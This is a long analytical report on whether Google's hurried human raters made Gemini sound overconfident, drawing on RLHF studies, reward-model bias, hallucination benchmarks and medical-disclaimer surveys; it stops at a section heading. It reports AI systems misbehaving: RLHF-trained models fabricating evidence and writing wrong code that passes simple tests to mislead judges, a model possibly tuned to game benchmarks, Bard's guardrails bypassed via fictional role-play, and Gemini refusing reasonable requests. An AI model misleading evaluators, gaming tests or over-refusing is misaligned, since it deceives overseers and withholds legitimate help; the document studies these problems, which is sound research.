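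An earlier slide from the trial suggests that Google used ratings more widely. The US Department of Justice (2023) adapted the slide from an exhibit that Google's own side had used. It lists two more ranking models that Google fine-tuned on rating data, RankBrain and DeepRank. According to the slide, Google also used ratings when it combined two other components with the rest of the ranking system. The ruling is the better source because the department modified the slide to make its case against Google, but the two agree on RankEmbedBERT.

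So in Search, Google used the same kind of score both to measure quality and to train models that rank results. Google still says on its help page that raters' responses don't directly affect ranking. Both can be true if "directly" refers only to the page the rater scored. A score for one bakery's page becomes one training example among many, and the model uses what it learned to rank pages no rater has seen.

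In Search, Google's phrase "not directly" has not ruled out training on ratings. Google used very similar wording for its chatbot, so it is harder to take that wording as meaning that Google doesn't train the chatbot on ratings.

The parallel is limited, because one team could train a ranking model on ratings without a different team training Gemini on them. The case was about competition in search, so the court had no reason to investigate what GlobalLogic's raters did for Gemini. It did find "sparse" evidence that Google trained Gemini on search users' behaviour. That finding concerned data such as clicks and queries, not raters' scores, so it does little to support or undermine Google's claim.

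The ruling comes closest to covering the chatbot in its description of AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above Google's search results. Google's Search team adapts Gemini for these summaries using a model called MAGIT, which it trains on "Search data". The government never established what kind of data that was or how much it mattered. It might include raters' scores, but nothing in the ruling indicates whether it does.

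The ruling also doesn't separate the effects of the scores and the clicks. The US District Court for the District of Columbia noted that RankEmbed produced better results than earlier ranking models while using a hundredth of their training data. That shows a small, well-chosen dataset can be very effective, but we can't credit the raters with the improvement.

### Fewer decisions for people

Raters may also matter less than they did in 2023, because programs can now check some answers. A program can run Gemini's code against a set of tests, or compare Gemini's solution to an equation with the known solution. Engineers can then reward correct answers without asking which answer a person prefers, so the model doesn't learn mistakes from raters who can't follow the maths.

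Another model can also judge answers that have no simple check. Google's answers to Stanford CRFM mention "critic feedback", which probably refers to such judgements, though Google doesn't define the term. Google also describes a safety process in which models generate difficult prompts and automated methods improve poor responses. These methods are loosely based on Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to written principles. People still revise some of the responses.

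These changes wouldn't reduce raters' influence evenly. Suppose 70 percent of the rewards in a training run come from programs that check answers, 20 percent from AI judges and 10 percent from a reward model trained on people's choices. The programs can check only things like code and maths. On questions such as whether it was wise to lower the voting age, or how gently to explain a diagnosis, all the reward comes from the other two sources, and people's choices account for a third of it. Raters could therefore keep a good deal of influence over Gemini's manner even if they lost most of their influence over its maths.

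An AI judge may not be independent of raters either. Google builds some of its automated judges to imitate human preferences, and a judge that learned from raters' hurried choices could repeat them millions of times. A judge that follows written principles would be less affected, since it could apply an explicit rule about uncertainty even if raters disliked the result.

Older ratings could also affect newer models through synthetic data. Google told Stanford CRFM that it uses earlier models, including Gemini 1.5, to generate synthetic data for training and evaluation. If ratings made Gemini 1.5 more confident or more cautious, its successors could learn the same tendency from text it generated, even though the ratings themselves would not appear in their training data.

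## How hurried or inexpert rating could favour confident answers

If ratings do reach a chatbot's training, or help decide which version Google releases, short deadlines and unfamiliar subjects could make the chatbot sound surer than it should. A rater who can't check an answer still has to judge it, and may rely on its tone, which is easy to notice. If many raters take confidence as a sign that the writer knows the answer, training can teach the chatbot to sound confident, even if the raters don't like confidence for its own sake.

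### How much checking it takes

Suppose raters compare many pairs of answers to factual questions. In each pair, one answer states something false without any doubt, and the other says "I think" and gets it right. Raters who check the fact always pick the hedged answer. Raters who don't check pick the confident one 65 percent of the time. If raters check a share q of the pairs, the confident answer's share of the wins is:

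(1 − q) × 0.65

The gap between the two reward scores is then the natural logarithm of the ratio of wins to losses, which comes from solving the Bradley–Terry formula for the gap. The last column of the table again assumes that the chatbot starts by giving each answer half the time and that the penalty β is 0.1.

| Pairs checked | Confident answer wins | Reward gap | Chatbot gives the confident answer after training |
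|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 65% | +0.62 | Over 99% |
| 10% | 58.5% | +0.34 | 97% |
| 23% | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 40% | 39% | −0.45 | 1% |

Training teaches the chatbot to give the false answer if raters check fewer than about 23 percent of the pairs, and to avoid it if they check more.

Under the earlier assumptions about Bard's deadlines, a rater with three minutes could check one claim out of a dozen. If one claim is false and the rater chooses which to check at random, they would catch the mistake 8 percent of the time. With five minutes, they could check four claims and would catch it 33 percent of the time. They would do better to check the point where the two answers disagree, but they would have to notice the disagreement first.

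The 65 percent figure is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. The sign changes at 9 percent checked if unchecked raters pick the confident answer 55 percent of the time, and at 38 percent checked if they pick it 80 percent of the time.

Confident answers are often right, which makes caution harder to teach. Suppose raters compare pairs of answers, one confident and one cautious. In 80 percent of pairs both answers are right, and raters pick the confident one 65 percent of the time because it reads better. In the other 20 percent the confident answer is false, and raters always notice and pick the cautious one. The confident answer still wins 52 percent of all comparisons. A reward model that can't distinguish true claims from false ones could learn only from the wording, so it would learn a slight preference for confidence even though the raters caught every mistake.

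### Missed errors in assertive answers

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether tone affects the errors people notice. They instructed language models to write authoritatively or in a "cautious, defensive and uncertain way". Crowdworkers marked errors in the answers without seeing the instruction, and the researchers checked a sample of 300 themselves.

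| Style requested | Answers with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers marked cautious answers as wrong about three times as often as assertive ones, but the researchers found twice as many errors in the assertive answers.

The cautious answers tended to be shorter and contain fewer claims that could be wrong, so the results don't show that a cautious tone makes a model more accurate. The researchers also knew what they were testing and accept that their own ratings were not strictly unbiased. But neither problem easily explains why crowdworkers marked the fewest errors in the answers that contained the most errors.

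These crowdworkers worked at about the pace of Bard's raters. They earned 60 pence for checking two answers for seven kinds of error, and their median pay was above £13 an hour, so a typical pair of answers took less than three minutes. Their instructions were to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, whereas Google told Bard's raters they needn't check facts rigorously. But the crowdworkers had no deadline, so the experiment can't separate the effect of haste from that of not knowing the subject.

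Hosking and colleagues also included answers that belonged to a different question. Crowdworkers rated these lower more than 97 percent of the time, so they were paying attention. But they also marked them as factually wrong more often, even though they were told to judge facts regardless of the question. Separate boxes for truth and style may therefore not produce separate judgements, because a rater's general impression can affect both. This is relevant to Google's reply that some raters judge only presentation or the parts they understand.

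More recent evidence comes from *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), in which people decided whether to accept an AI system's answers. When the researchers added hedges to all the wrong answers and none of the right ones, acceptance of the wrong answers fell from 59 to 34 percent, and people's estimates of their correctness fell by 17 points. Acceptance of the right answers barely changed. The system's own hedges were less accurate (13 of the 42 were on right answers) and had no statistically significant effect on acceptance.

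If a chatbot hedges mostly when it is wrong, a rater who can't check the facts does well to pick the unhedged answer. But if engineers then train the chatbot on those choices, it can win more comparisons by dropping its hedges without getting any more facts right. Hedging then becomes a less useful guide to accuracy for everyone else.

### Hedges lose, but boasts don't win

Raters might be rewarding certainty or only penalising doubt. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) looked for both in four public preference datasets by counting phrases such as "I'm certain" and "I'm not sure". Expressions of doubt appeared in 5.02 percent of the texts that lost comparisons and 4.47 percent of those that won. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in the losing texts, at 2.95 percent against 2.72 percent. In direct comparisons, hedged texts won 9 percent less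 often than plain ones.

Plain statements therefore usually won. *The Polite Liar* (2025), an essay arguing that training teaches models to sound sure, claims that in preference data "fluency and confidence are rewarded". That is true only if "confidence" includes plain statements, as it apparently does to readers. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people the openings of an AI's answers to hard questions about capital cities. The participants relied on plain openings nearly 90 percent of the time, about as often as on "I'm certain". When the opening expressed doubt, they chose to look up the answer about 90 percent of the time.

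The preference against hedges is also much weaker than in the worked example. Plain texts won about 52 or 55 percent of the time, depending on how one reads "9 percent less often", compared with 65 percent in the example. If raters who don't check had this weaker preference, the overall preference would switch to hedged texts once only 5 to 8 percent of choices were checked. But the datasets mix checked and unchecked choices, and the texts differed in much more than their hedges, so the figure is a poor guide to how a hurried rater would choose.

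### What reward models learn

A mild preference among raters can become a strong one in a reward model. Zhou and colleagues tested an open OpenAssistant reward model trained on those same datasets. It gave plain openings an average score of 4.03, expressions of certainty 0.82 and expressions of doubt −1.86. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap between plain and doubtful openings implies that the plain one would win more than 99 percent of the time. This exaggerates the effect on complete answers, because the researchers scored openings like "I think it's" without the city that would complete the answer.

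In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of stated confidence by adding a high confidence score to one copy of an answer and a low score to another. The reward models consistently rated the high-confidence copy above the other, whether the answer was good or bad. When the researchers gave the worse of two answers a high confidence score and the better one a low score, the models rated the worse answer higher much more often than before.

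Leng and colleagues asked chatbots to rate their confidence from 0 to 10. Those trained on preferences mostly gave scores near the top, while the same models gave a wider range of scores before that training.

That doesn't always worsen calibration, however. The researchers write that ordinary RLHF degraded it, but their results are mixed. For one of their two models, Llama3-8B, calibration error (the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy) fell in nine of twelve comparisons. On school maths problems with step-by-step reasoning, for example, the model became surer, but its accuracy also rose from 55 to 74 percent, and the error fell from 0.44 to 0.26. For the other model, Mistral-7B, the error mostly rose, though usually by very little.

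Later reward models are also biased against hedging. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, including the leader of a widely used ranking. They put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of some answers. All five models scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was hedged. When the right answer had the hedge, their accuracy at picking it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6 percent. One of the five was the OpenAssistant model from the 2024 experiment, so only four are new evidence.

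None of these tests shows that haste caused the bias. The reward models could have learned it from careful people who found hedges annoying. But the tests do show that if hurried raters at Google marked down hedged answers, an ordinary reward model would be unlikely to correct for that.

### Training a model to convince people

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people judged answers from two models before and after RLHF. One model answered questions about long passages, and the other wrote programs. People had three minutes to judge the answer to a question and ten to judge a program. The table gives the share of wrong answers that they accepted as right.

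| Task and source of the reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements from people with no time limit | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, votes from users of the website Chatbot Arena | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the models were barely better at the tasks but were more persuasive. The reading model produced more convincing fabricated evidence, including statistics, and more consistent arguments for wrong answers. The programming model's incorrect programs were harder to read but passed the simple tests people tried.

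The time limits applied to the people judging the finished models, not to those whose judgements trained them, so this doesn't prove that three-minute raters make a chatbot worse. In the first row, the reward came from people who had all the time they wanted, so unhurried feedback can also teach a model to mislead. The experiment still fits the worry about hurried raters, because the judges didn't have time to read a whole passage, which averaged about 5,000 tokens and would take roughly a quarter of an hour to read. They had to rely partly on the model's argument, much as a Bard rater with no time to search had to rely on the answer.

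Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for actually being right, and those models misled people far less often when they were wrong. This suggests that the persuasion came from errors in the reward.

An invented statistic has much the same appeal as the exact but wrong date in the *Moonwalker* example, though the experiment did not measure hedging.

### Haste and inexperience on their own

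None of these experiments gave some raters less time than others, or compared novices with specialists under otherwise equal conditions. Wen and colleagues say that they did not study evaluators of varying ability. The researchers in the assertiveness experiment found more errors than crowdworkers did, but they probably also took more care. The claim that haste increases a preference for confidence is therefore a plausible inference from separate findings.

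*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) supplies part of that link from research on surveys and decisions. People often give an answer even when they have no opinion, and time pressure encourages snap judgements. In one set of ratings of how harmful prompts were, removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict for 18.6 percent of prompts. The inconsistent ratings leaned in one direction, so averaging didn't cancel them out. The test covered only harm, so it doesn't show whether ratings of confidence would lean the same way.

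Raters are inconsistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer only 68 percent of the time. If each person had a settled preference and made mistakes equally often in both sessions, their choices would match that preference about 80 percent of the time. Such mistakes would weaken a bias but not reverse it. If raters truly preferred the confident answer in 65 percent of comparisons, they would choose it in 59 percent, which is still more than enough for training to exaggerate.

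Low effort could also lead raters to miss errors. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) tested people who were correcting labels suggested by an AI, where leaving a mistake alone saves work. It found a weak tendency to under-report errors, and extra pay for the best performers made no meaningful difference. Bard raters who searched for mistakes similarly had to do more work in the same paid time.

Inexperience might matter most when raters don't recognise it. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) reviews earlier research in which annotators' stated confidence was usually reliable, but unskilled annotators tended to overrate themselves. So some Gemini raters who lacked expertise may not have added the required note.

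Raters with relevant expertise can also miss errors. The people who judged the programs were computing and electronics students with Python experience. They had ten minutes and could run the code, but they accepted nearly half of the trained model's wrong programs.

### When raters would favour hedging or brevity

Guidelines can push in the opposite direction by punishing a confident mistake more heavily than a hedged one. Suppose a hedge costs an answer 0.3 points because it is less pleasant to read, but cuts the penalty for a mistake from 4 points to 1. The chatbot is wrong on 20 percent of such claims, and raters catch a share d of its mistakes. Hedging earns a higher average score when:

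0.2 × d × (4 − 1) > 0.3

That is true when raters catch more than half of the mistakes. If hurried raters catch only one in ten, the hedge would have to save more than 15 points per mistake, not 3, to be worth including. Strict guidelines therefore do little to encourage caution unless raters also have the time and knowledge to apply them.

Even a rater who knows nothing about the subject can see whether a required disclaimer is there. A rater with one minute could reliably mark down a medical answer for not advising the user to see a doctor, but miss a wrong dose in the same answer. Hurried rating could therefore make a chatbot more confident about dates but more guarded about medicine.

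Llama 2 Chat, a Meta model trained with RLHF, shows that a model can be both assertive and cautious. Hosking and colleagues found it more assertive than other models at a given level of quality. Yet when they asked it how to make sloe gin, it warned that this might be illegal in some places and that some recipes might contain toxic ingredients. Command, a model without RLHF, just gave a recipe. Llama 2's caution may not have come from the raters, though, because the researchers' prompt also told it to be safe and avoid harmful content.

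In the same research, refusing a reasonable request lowered raters' overall quality scores more than any other fault, and much more than a factual error did. A cautious chatbot can therefore lose points by hedging so heavily that it doesn't answer.

Haste might also favour short answers, because a rater can finish reading them. That would usually put hedged answers at a disadvantage, since hedges add length, but a short answer can also be vague. The evidence doesn't clearly support this idea. Crowdworkers who scored overall quality earned 30 pence a pair, which implies they spent under a minute and a half on most pairs, yet they preferred longer answers until repetition became a problem.

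Fein and colleagues found that the oldest of the five reward models they studied favoured long answers, while several newer ones favoured short ones, apparently because their developers had overcorrected. Those newer models could give a careful answer a lower score for being long, even if the raters had liked it.

### Cancelling the bias

A company that suspects its raters of trusting confident answers can change what it asks of them. Under the rules in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026), raters judged correctness first and could consider length, fluency, politeness and formatting only to break a tie. The raters had science or engineering degrees, saw the correct answer beside the two responses, and could choose "cannot judge", which keeps guesses out of the data. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that survey results can change dramatically when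 people can say they don't know. GlobalLogic's raters lost the closest thing they had to this option when Google stopped letting them skip specialist prompts.

Collecting more ratings makes the more popular answer win more often, so it doesn't remove a bias that raters share. In the worked example, when raters check 10 percent of pairs, a single rater picks the confident false answer 58.5 percent of the time, and a majority of nine picks it 70 percent of the time. When they check 40 percent, those figures fall to 39 percent and 25 percent.

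A little expert review can help more. Suppose raters check 10 percent of the pairs. Suppose the company also sends a random share of all pairs to specialists who always choose correctly, and uses their choices instead of the raters'. The confident false answer loses its lead once specialists handle about 15 percent of the pairs. The company could need fewer specialists if it sent them the pairs whose answers disagree about a fact.

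*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, examines how to help people check facts in AI output. Using either an AI rater or a human rater, depending on how confident the AI was, gave better results than using either alone. Showing people search results and evidence also made them more accurate, but when the AI assistant showed its own verdict, explanation and confidence, people relied on it too much. The same weakness makes confident answers hard to rate, and a company could easily reintroduce it with a tool meant to help raters.

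Engineers can also correct the reward itself. One method from Leng and colleagues adjusts each reward according to the confidence the chatbot states:

adjusted reward = r + 2 × (r − average) × (s − 0.5)

Here r is the reward for the answer without its confidence score, and s is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. If an answer scores one point above the running average, stating a confidence of 0.9 adds 0.8 points. If it scores one point below, stating 0.9 subtracts 0.8 points, while stating 0.1 adds 0.8. On a test of everyday knowledge, this method cut Llama3-8B's calibration error from 0.17 under ordinary RLHF to 0.05, with almost no change in accuracy.

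If hurried raters have trained the reward model to score a false answer above average, the method's formula still gives the chatbot extra reward for expressing confidence in that answer.

Fein and colleagues instead compared reward models' internal states on hedged and unhedged versions of the same answers, found the direction in which the two differed, and removed it. The models then scored direct answers higher on questions they could judge correctly and hedged answers higher on those they got wrong. The method needed few labelled examples and no retraining. A company with careless raters could therefore still have a reward model that doesn't mark answers down for hedging, provided it tested for the problem.

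### How far this applies to Google's raters

None of these experiments used Google's guidelines, workforce or reward models. The finding most likely to apply to Google's raters is that people miss more errors in assertive text. It came from ordinary English speakers who worked at about the speed of the shortest Bard deadlines and had stricter instructions to check facts. The people who judged the reading answers were also mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, similar to GlobalLogic's recruits.

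The size of the effect is much less certain. Google's raters studied guidelines and did the work for months, so they may have learned to distrust a smooth answer, or to get through the queue faster. They also often saw two answers side by side, and if one gives the date as 1983 and the other as 1988, the rater knows what to look up. The people in Wen and colleagues' experiment judged one answer at a time. Raters who compared Gemini with Claude had up to 30 minutes, far longer than anyone in these experiments is known to have had.

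The evidence from reward models matches Google's situation less closely. Fein and colleagues tested open models with at most about eight billion parameters, and Google could be using something larger, better corrected or different in kind. Google could test its own raters for the bias fairly cheaply. It would need pairs of answers, one known to be true and the other false, with two versions of each pair, one hedging the true answer and one hedging the false answer. It would also need to randomly assign raters a time limit of three or thirty minutes.

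## How confident and how hedged Gemini's answers are, and other explanations

The raters can help explain a style only if Gemini actually has it. Three parts of that style need separate evidence, because a chatbot can change in one without changing in the others: how readily Gemini answers factual questions when it doesn't know the answer, how often it adds warnings to medical or legal answers, and whether it takes sides on contested subjects.

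### Bard in its first weeks

For *Google's AI-powered Bard is put to the test*, Associated Press reporter Liedtke (2023) spent several hours questioning Bard within a week of its launch. Google had programmed Bard to warn users that it made mistakes, and it readily did so, saying "I am still under development, and I am not perfect." But when Liedtke asked about himself, it gave him the wrong university and three newspaper jobs he had never mentioned having. It also wrote three drafts of a short story about Elizabeth Holmes, the former head of the blood-testing company Theranos. One draft said she was convicted on every charge, while another correctly gave four convictions but left out her four acquittals. The disagreement suggested that Bard's information was unreliable, yet Liedtke reports no hedge in the draft that had her convicted on every charge.

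Bard was more careful about matters of taste. When Liedtke asked for the greatest guitarist of all time, it listed candidates from Jimmy Page to Django Reinhardt before calling Jimi Hendrix "a strong contender". So Bard was already mixing general warnings, flat errors and hedged opinions in March 2023, at least in one reporter's conversation.

In a larger test in April, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, tried to make Bard produce false narratives on 100 topics, including vaccines, climate change and antisemitic myths. Bard endorsed 96 of them, according to Prakash (2023), in *With the right prompts Google's Bard can easily jump its guardrails*. In 78 of those answers, it gave no sign that the claim was disputed.

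These figures are often a poor guide to how Bard normally talked, because the researchers asked it to play a part. In one prompt, they asked Bard to imagine writing a fantasy book in which a government invented an illness called "C0v1d". A convincing character in such a book would state a conspiracy theory without hedging. The test did show that people could easily get around Bard's safeguards, but it didn't compare Bard with other chatbots. In a similar test, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, got misinformation from Bard on 76 of 100 prompts, but it had also found very high rates for OpenAI's GPT-4.

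### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

The best measurements of Gemini's factual confidence come from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Its benchmark, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), has 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software, science and the humanities. The model being tested has no search engine and must give only a short answer, such as a date or a name. The instructions say that if it doesn't know, it is better to say so than to get the answer wrong. Another model marks each answer as right, partly right, wrong or not attempted.

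The benchmark's "hallucination rate" is narrower than it sounds:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

The hallucination rate leaves out every question the model got right, so it measures how often a model that lacks the right answer gives a wrong one. In November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro answered 53 percent of the questions correctly, more than any other model, but had a hallucination rate of 88 percent, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Out of 100 questions, that means 53 right answers, about 41 wrong ones and about 6 that were partly right or not attempted.

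The table compares it with rivals and with later models. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Model | Results reported | Right answers | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 53% | 88% | 41 |
| GPT-5 (high) | November 2025 | 39% | 81% | 49 |
| Grok 4 | November 2025 | 39% | 64% | 39 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | November 2025 | 36% | 48% | 31 |
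| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | 51% | 15% | 7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | October 2026 | 63% | 51% | 19 |

In 2025, Gemini guessed more often than these rivals when it lacked the answer, though only a little more often than GPT-5. It gave fewer wrong answers overall than GPT-5 because it got more questions right. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash also had rates of 88 percent, so Google had made its model much more knowledgeable without making it any more likely to decline a question it couldn't answer. Gemini 3 Flash was slightly worse, at 91 percent, according to TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart*. At the other end, Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, had a rate of 26 percent in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025).

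The 88 percent rate means that Gemini rarely declined to answer, even when told that declining was better than a mistake. The benchmark doesn't directly measure confident wording, because the instruction to give only the answer leaves little room for "I think", and a hedged guess would probably still count as wrong.

A Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, marked the answers, which might also raise suspicion of bias. Jackson and colleagues chose it because it agreed with human markers more closely than the other models they tried. Answers as short as a date leave little room for bias, and Gemini's high rate in 2025 hardly suggests any.

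### The reversal in 2026

By spring 2026, Google had cut Gemini's rate from 88 percent to about 52 percent or less between two neighbouring versions. An Artificial Analysis leaderboard from that spring put Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first on the benchmark's overall index, with 33 points. The index adds a point for each right answer per 100 questions and subtracts one for each wrong answer. No model except GPT-5.5 got more than about 56 percent right. If Gemini 3.1 Pro got 56 out of 100 right, a score of 33 means it got 23 of the other 44 wrong, a rate of 52 percent. If it got fewer right, the rate was lower.

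Gemini 4 Argon, which Google announced on 30 September 2026, brought the rate down to 15 percent, the lowest among leading models according to Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'*. Engadget puts GPT-6 Astra's rate at 54 percent, and the French edition of Tom's Hardware puts it at 51 percent in *Google Gemini 4 Argon*. By either figure, Argon was far more likely than Astra to leave a question unanswered.

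This restraint also meant that Argon got fewer questions right, 51 percent against Astra's 63 percent. On the rounded figures in the table, each would score about 44 on the index, Argon by making fewer mistakes and Astra by giving more correct answers, some of which may have been guesses. Counting only answers that were right or wrong, Argon was right about 87 percent of the time and Astra about 77 percent.

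A revised version of the test gives a similar result. As of 1 November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Argon with the lowest hallucination rate, 4 percent, followed by the newer Gemini 4 Carbon at 11 percent. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) wrongly calls Carbon the least likely to hallucinate. Carbon leads the overall index, with 54 points, because it combines a low hallucination rate with more right answers.

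Argon may not be as restrained in ordinary use as it is on the test. Bloomberg's sources at Google, as reported by the French edition of Tom's Hardware, worried that engineers had tuned the model to do well on tests at the expense of the product. Artificial Analysis has published a tenth of its original questions, so a company could train on those. But across 86 models, average scores on the public and private questions of the revised test were almost identical, which is evidence against widespread memorising. Tuning a model to abstain whenever a prompt recommends it would be harder to detect, because it would help equally on both sets. A model tuned that way might be less restrained in the Gemini app, where most people don't tell it that giving no answer is better than making a mistake.

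Gemini 2.5 and the first Gemini 3 models bluffed more than their rivals, but as of late 2026, the newest Gemini models bluff less than nearly all of their competitors on the same company's tests.

### Medical and legal caution

The most useful comparison for medical caution is *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025). Between February and April 2025, they gave models from five companies 500 medical questions drawn from what patients search for online, and 1,500 medical images with prompts such as "What does my chest X-ray mean?" Each model received every question and image three times. The table gives the percentage of answers that contained a disclaimer.

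| | Gemini 1.5 Flash (2024) | Gemini 2.0 Flash (2025) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written questions | 57.2 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Mammograms | 57.2 | 26.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Chest X-rays | 54.1 | 68.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Skin images | 33.8 | 26.0 | 3.1 | 0 |

On written questions, Gemini went from being far more cautious than its rivals to about as cautious. On images it remained more cautious than they were, and its newer version gave more disclaimers about chest X-rays than the older one. The study's headline average for images in 2025, 1.05 percent, can't be right if it includes Gemini, since these four models average about 10 percent. The figures for individual models are safer to rely on.

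The high rate for written questions in 2024 may also have been specific to Gemini 1.5 Flash, not typical of Gemini models. The study's average across nine models that year was only 7.5 percent, and Gemini 1.5 Flash and two Claude models account for nearly all of it. If the average weights each model equally, Gemini 1.5 Pro must have given hardly any disclaimers.

Sharma and colleagues counted only explicit statements such as "I am not qualified to give medical advice", and not advice to consult a doctor, which is also a hedge. Gemini 2.0 Flash could therefore have stopped saying "I am an AI" while still telling most people to see a doctor. The researchers also used the models through Google's programming interface, so they would have missed any notice that the app displays.

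Legal caution is much harder to assess. Sharma and colleagues asked no legal questions. The Artificial Analysis benchmark covers law, but it tests for admissions of ignorance, not recommendations to see a lawyer. In 2023, Google told employees to vote down legal advice from Bard, but that instruction doesn't show how Gemini answers today.

### Neutrality on contested subjects

Google's *Our approach to the Gemini app*, online by July 2024, says that if a user asks for an "opinion" on a contested subject without sharing their own, Gemini "should respond with a range of views". For example, if asked whether North or South Dakota is better, it should point out that people disagree and offer relevant information.

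Under the policy, Gemini should state settled facts plainly and give balanced answers on open questions. If someone asks for arguments that the moon landing was fake, it should explain why the claim is false and then mention some popular arguments for it. It should also write one-sided text when a user requests it, such as a letter on how lower taxes would support communities.

The last part has better evidence than the rest. Philosophy Bench, a 2026 test, gives models 100 ethical dilemmas, such as a sales executive demanding confidential customer data before a deadline. The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its ethical approach more than any other model when the instructions favoured rules or outcomes. This fits a policy of following the user's directions. Gemini 3.1 Pro was itself one of the three models judging the answers, though the verdict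 required a majority.

Gemini can also drop the hedging altogether when told to. In October 2026, the analytics firm ModelCompare asked 14 models for their most controversial opinion about humans and told them not to hedge. Gemini 4 Argon replied that people evolved to win arguments and secure status, not to find truth, according to NDTV's *'They Don't Have Principles'*. Most of its rivals were about as blunt. The exercise didn't measure how often each model would hedge without the instruction, and neither did Philosophy Bench. So these tests can't establish that Gemini is more neutral than ChatGPT or Claude, though there is good evidence that Google wants it to be neutral by default.

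### What else could produce this style

Google's published policy is enough to explain Gemini's neutrality. In it, Google described the behaviour it wanted and gave examples of how it was training Gemini to respond. Raters may have helped to teach that behaviour, since the same page says that Google depends on "a global network of raters to help train and test Gemini", but the aim would still have come from the policy.

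The product's built-in warning that Bard could make mistakes is a different kind of caution, because it applied equally to every answer. It couldn't help Liedtke tell that his biography named the wrong university but was otherwise mostly right. It also isn't evidence of calibration, since a company can display such a notice under every answer even if each claim is worded with complete confidence.

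Safety tuning is the most likely source of Gemini's medical warnings and refusals. Google trains Gemini on policy guidelines and checks its draft answers against them before showing one to users. In its overview of the app, Google says Gemini sometimes misapplies the guidelines and refuses a reasonable request. It may also answer a question about one side of an issue but refuse the same question about the other, which would look like political bias.

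Safety policy could also explain why warnings became rarer. By mid-2024 Google was aiming to reduce how many prompts Gemini refused. The blogger thezvi writes in *Gemini 4 Argon* that the model's policy bans medical advice that contradicts scientific or medical consensus but allows advice that agrees with it. A model that can identify the consensus and follows this rule has less need to add warnings to its medical answers.

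### Tests that reward a guess

Apart from the raters' preferences, the strongest explanation for unwarranted factual confidence is the way AI companies test their models. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that models invent plausible answers, like students facing a hard exam, because training and evaluation reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. The errors arise statistically, because a model that can't tell false statements from true ones will sometimes produce false ones. Neither the errors nor the reward for guessing depends on raters liking a confident tone.

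Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose a model faces 100 questions on which its best guess has a 10 percent chance of being right. If it guesses every time, it gains 10 points on average, and if it admits ignorance it gains none. If the test also deducts k points for a wrong answer, a guess with probability p of being right is worth:

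p − (1 − p) × k

Guessing then raises the expected score only when p is above k / (1 + k). The Artificial Analysis index sets k at 1, so a model should answer only when its chance of being right is above 50 percent. On the same 100 questions, guessing would lose 80 points. If k were 0.5, which Jackson and colleagues suggest as a possible future setting, the threshold would fall to one in three.

Tougher marking can over-reward refusing to answer. When the benchmark launched, a model that refused all 6,000 questions would have scored zero and placed fourth out of 36, though no model did this.

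Training on tasks that a program can check may reward guessing, as an ordinary test does. If the program gives a point for the right answer to a maths problem and nothing otherwise, the model scores best by guessing when it isn't sure. If the program deducts points for mistakes, the model can learn not to answer in those cases. Google hasn't said which scoring method it uses, so this training could have contributed to Gemini's bluffing in 2025, its restraint in 2026, or both.

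The whole industry shares these incentives, which would explain why GPT-5 guessed almost as often as Gemini, but not why Anthropic's models abstained so much more. In spring 2026, the newsletter article *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards* reported that GPT-5.5 had more knowledge than its peers but answered wrongly more often and abstained less often. Companies facing much the same public tests evidently chose to train their models differently.

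### Answers that draw on search results

In the app, Gemini can also use Google Search when answering. This should give some confident answers a better basis, because Gemini can take a date from a page instead of guessing. But Google says Gemini may search for the wrong thing, misunderstand the results, or use them badly in the answer. An exact figure will look just as authoritative if Gemini copied it from the wrong page.

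Search may therefore explain some specific, confident mistakes that users see in the app, but it can't explain the 88 percent rate in 2025, because the benchmark didn't allow searching. For the same reason, the benchmark doesn't measure how often the app bluffs when it has search results.

### Predictions of the rater explanation

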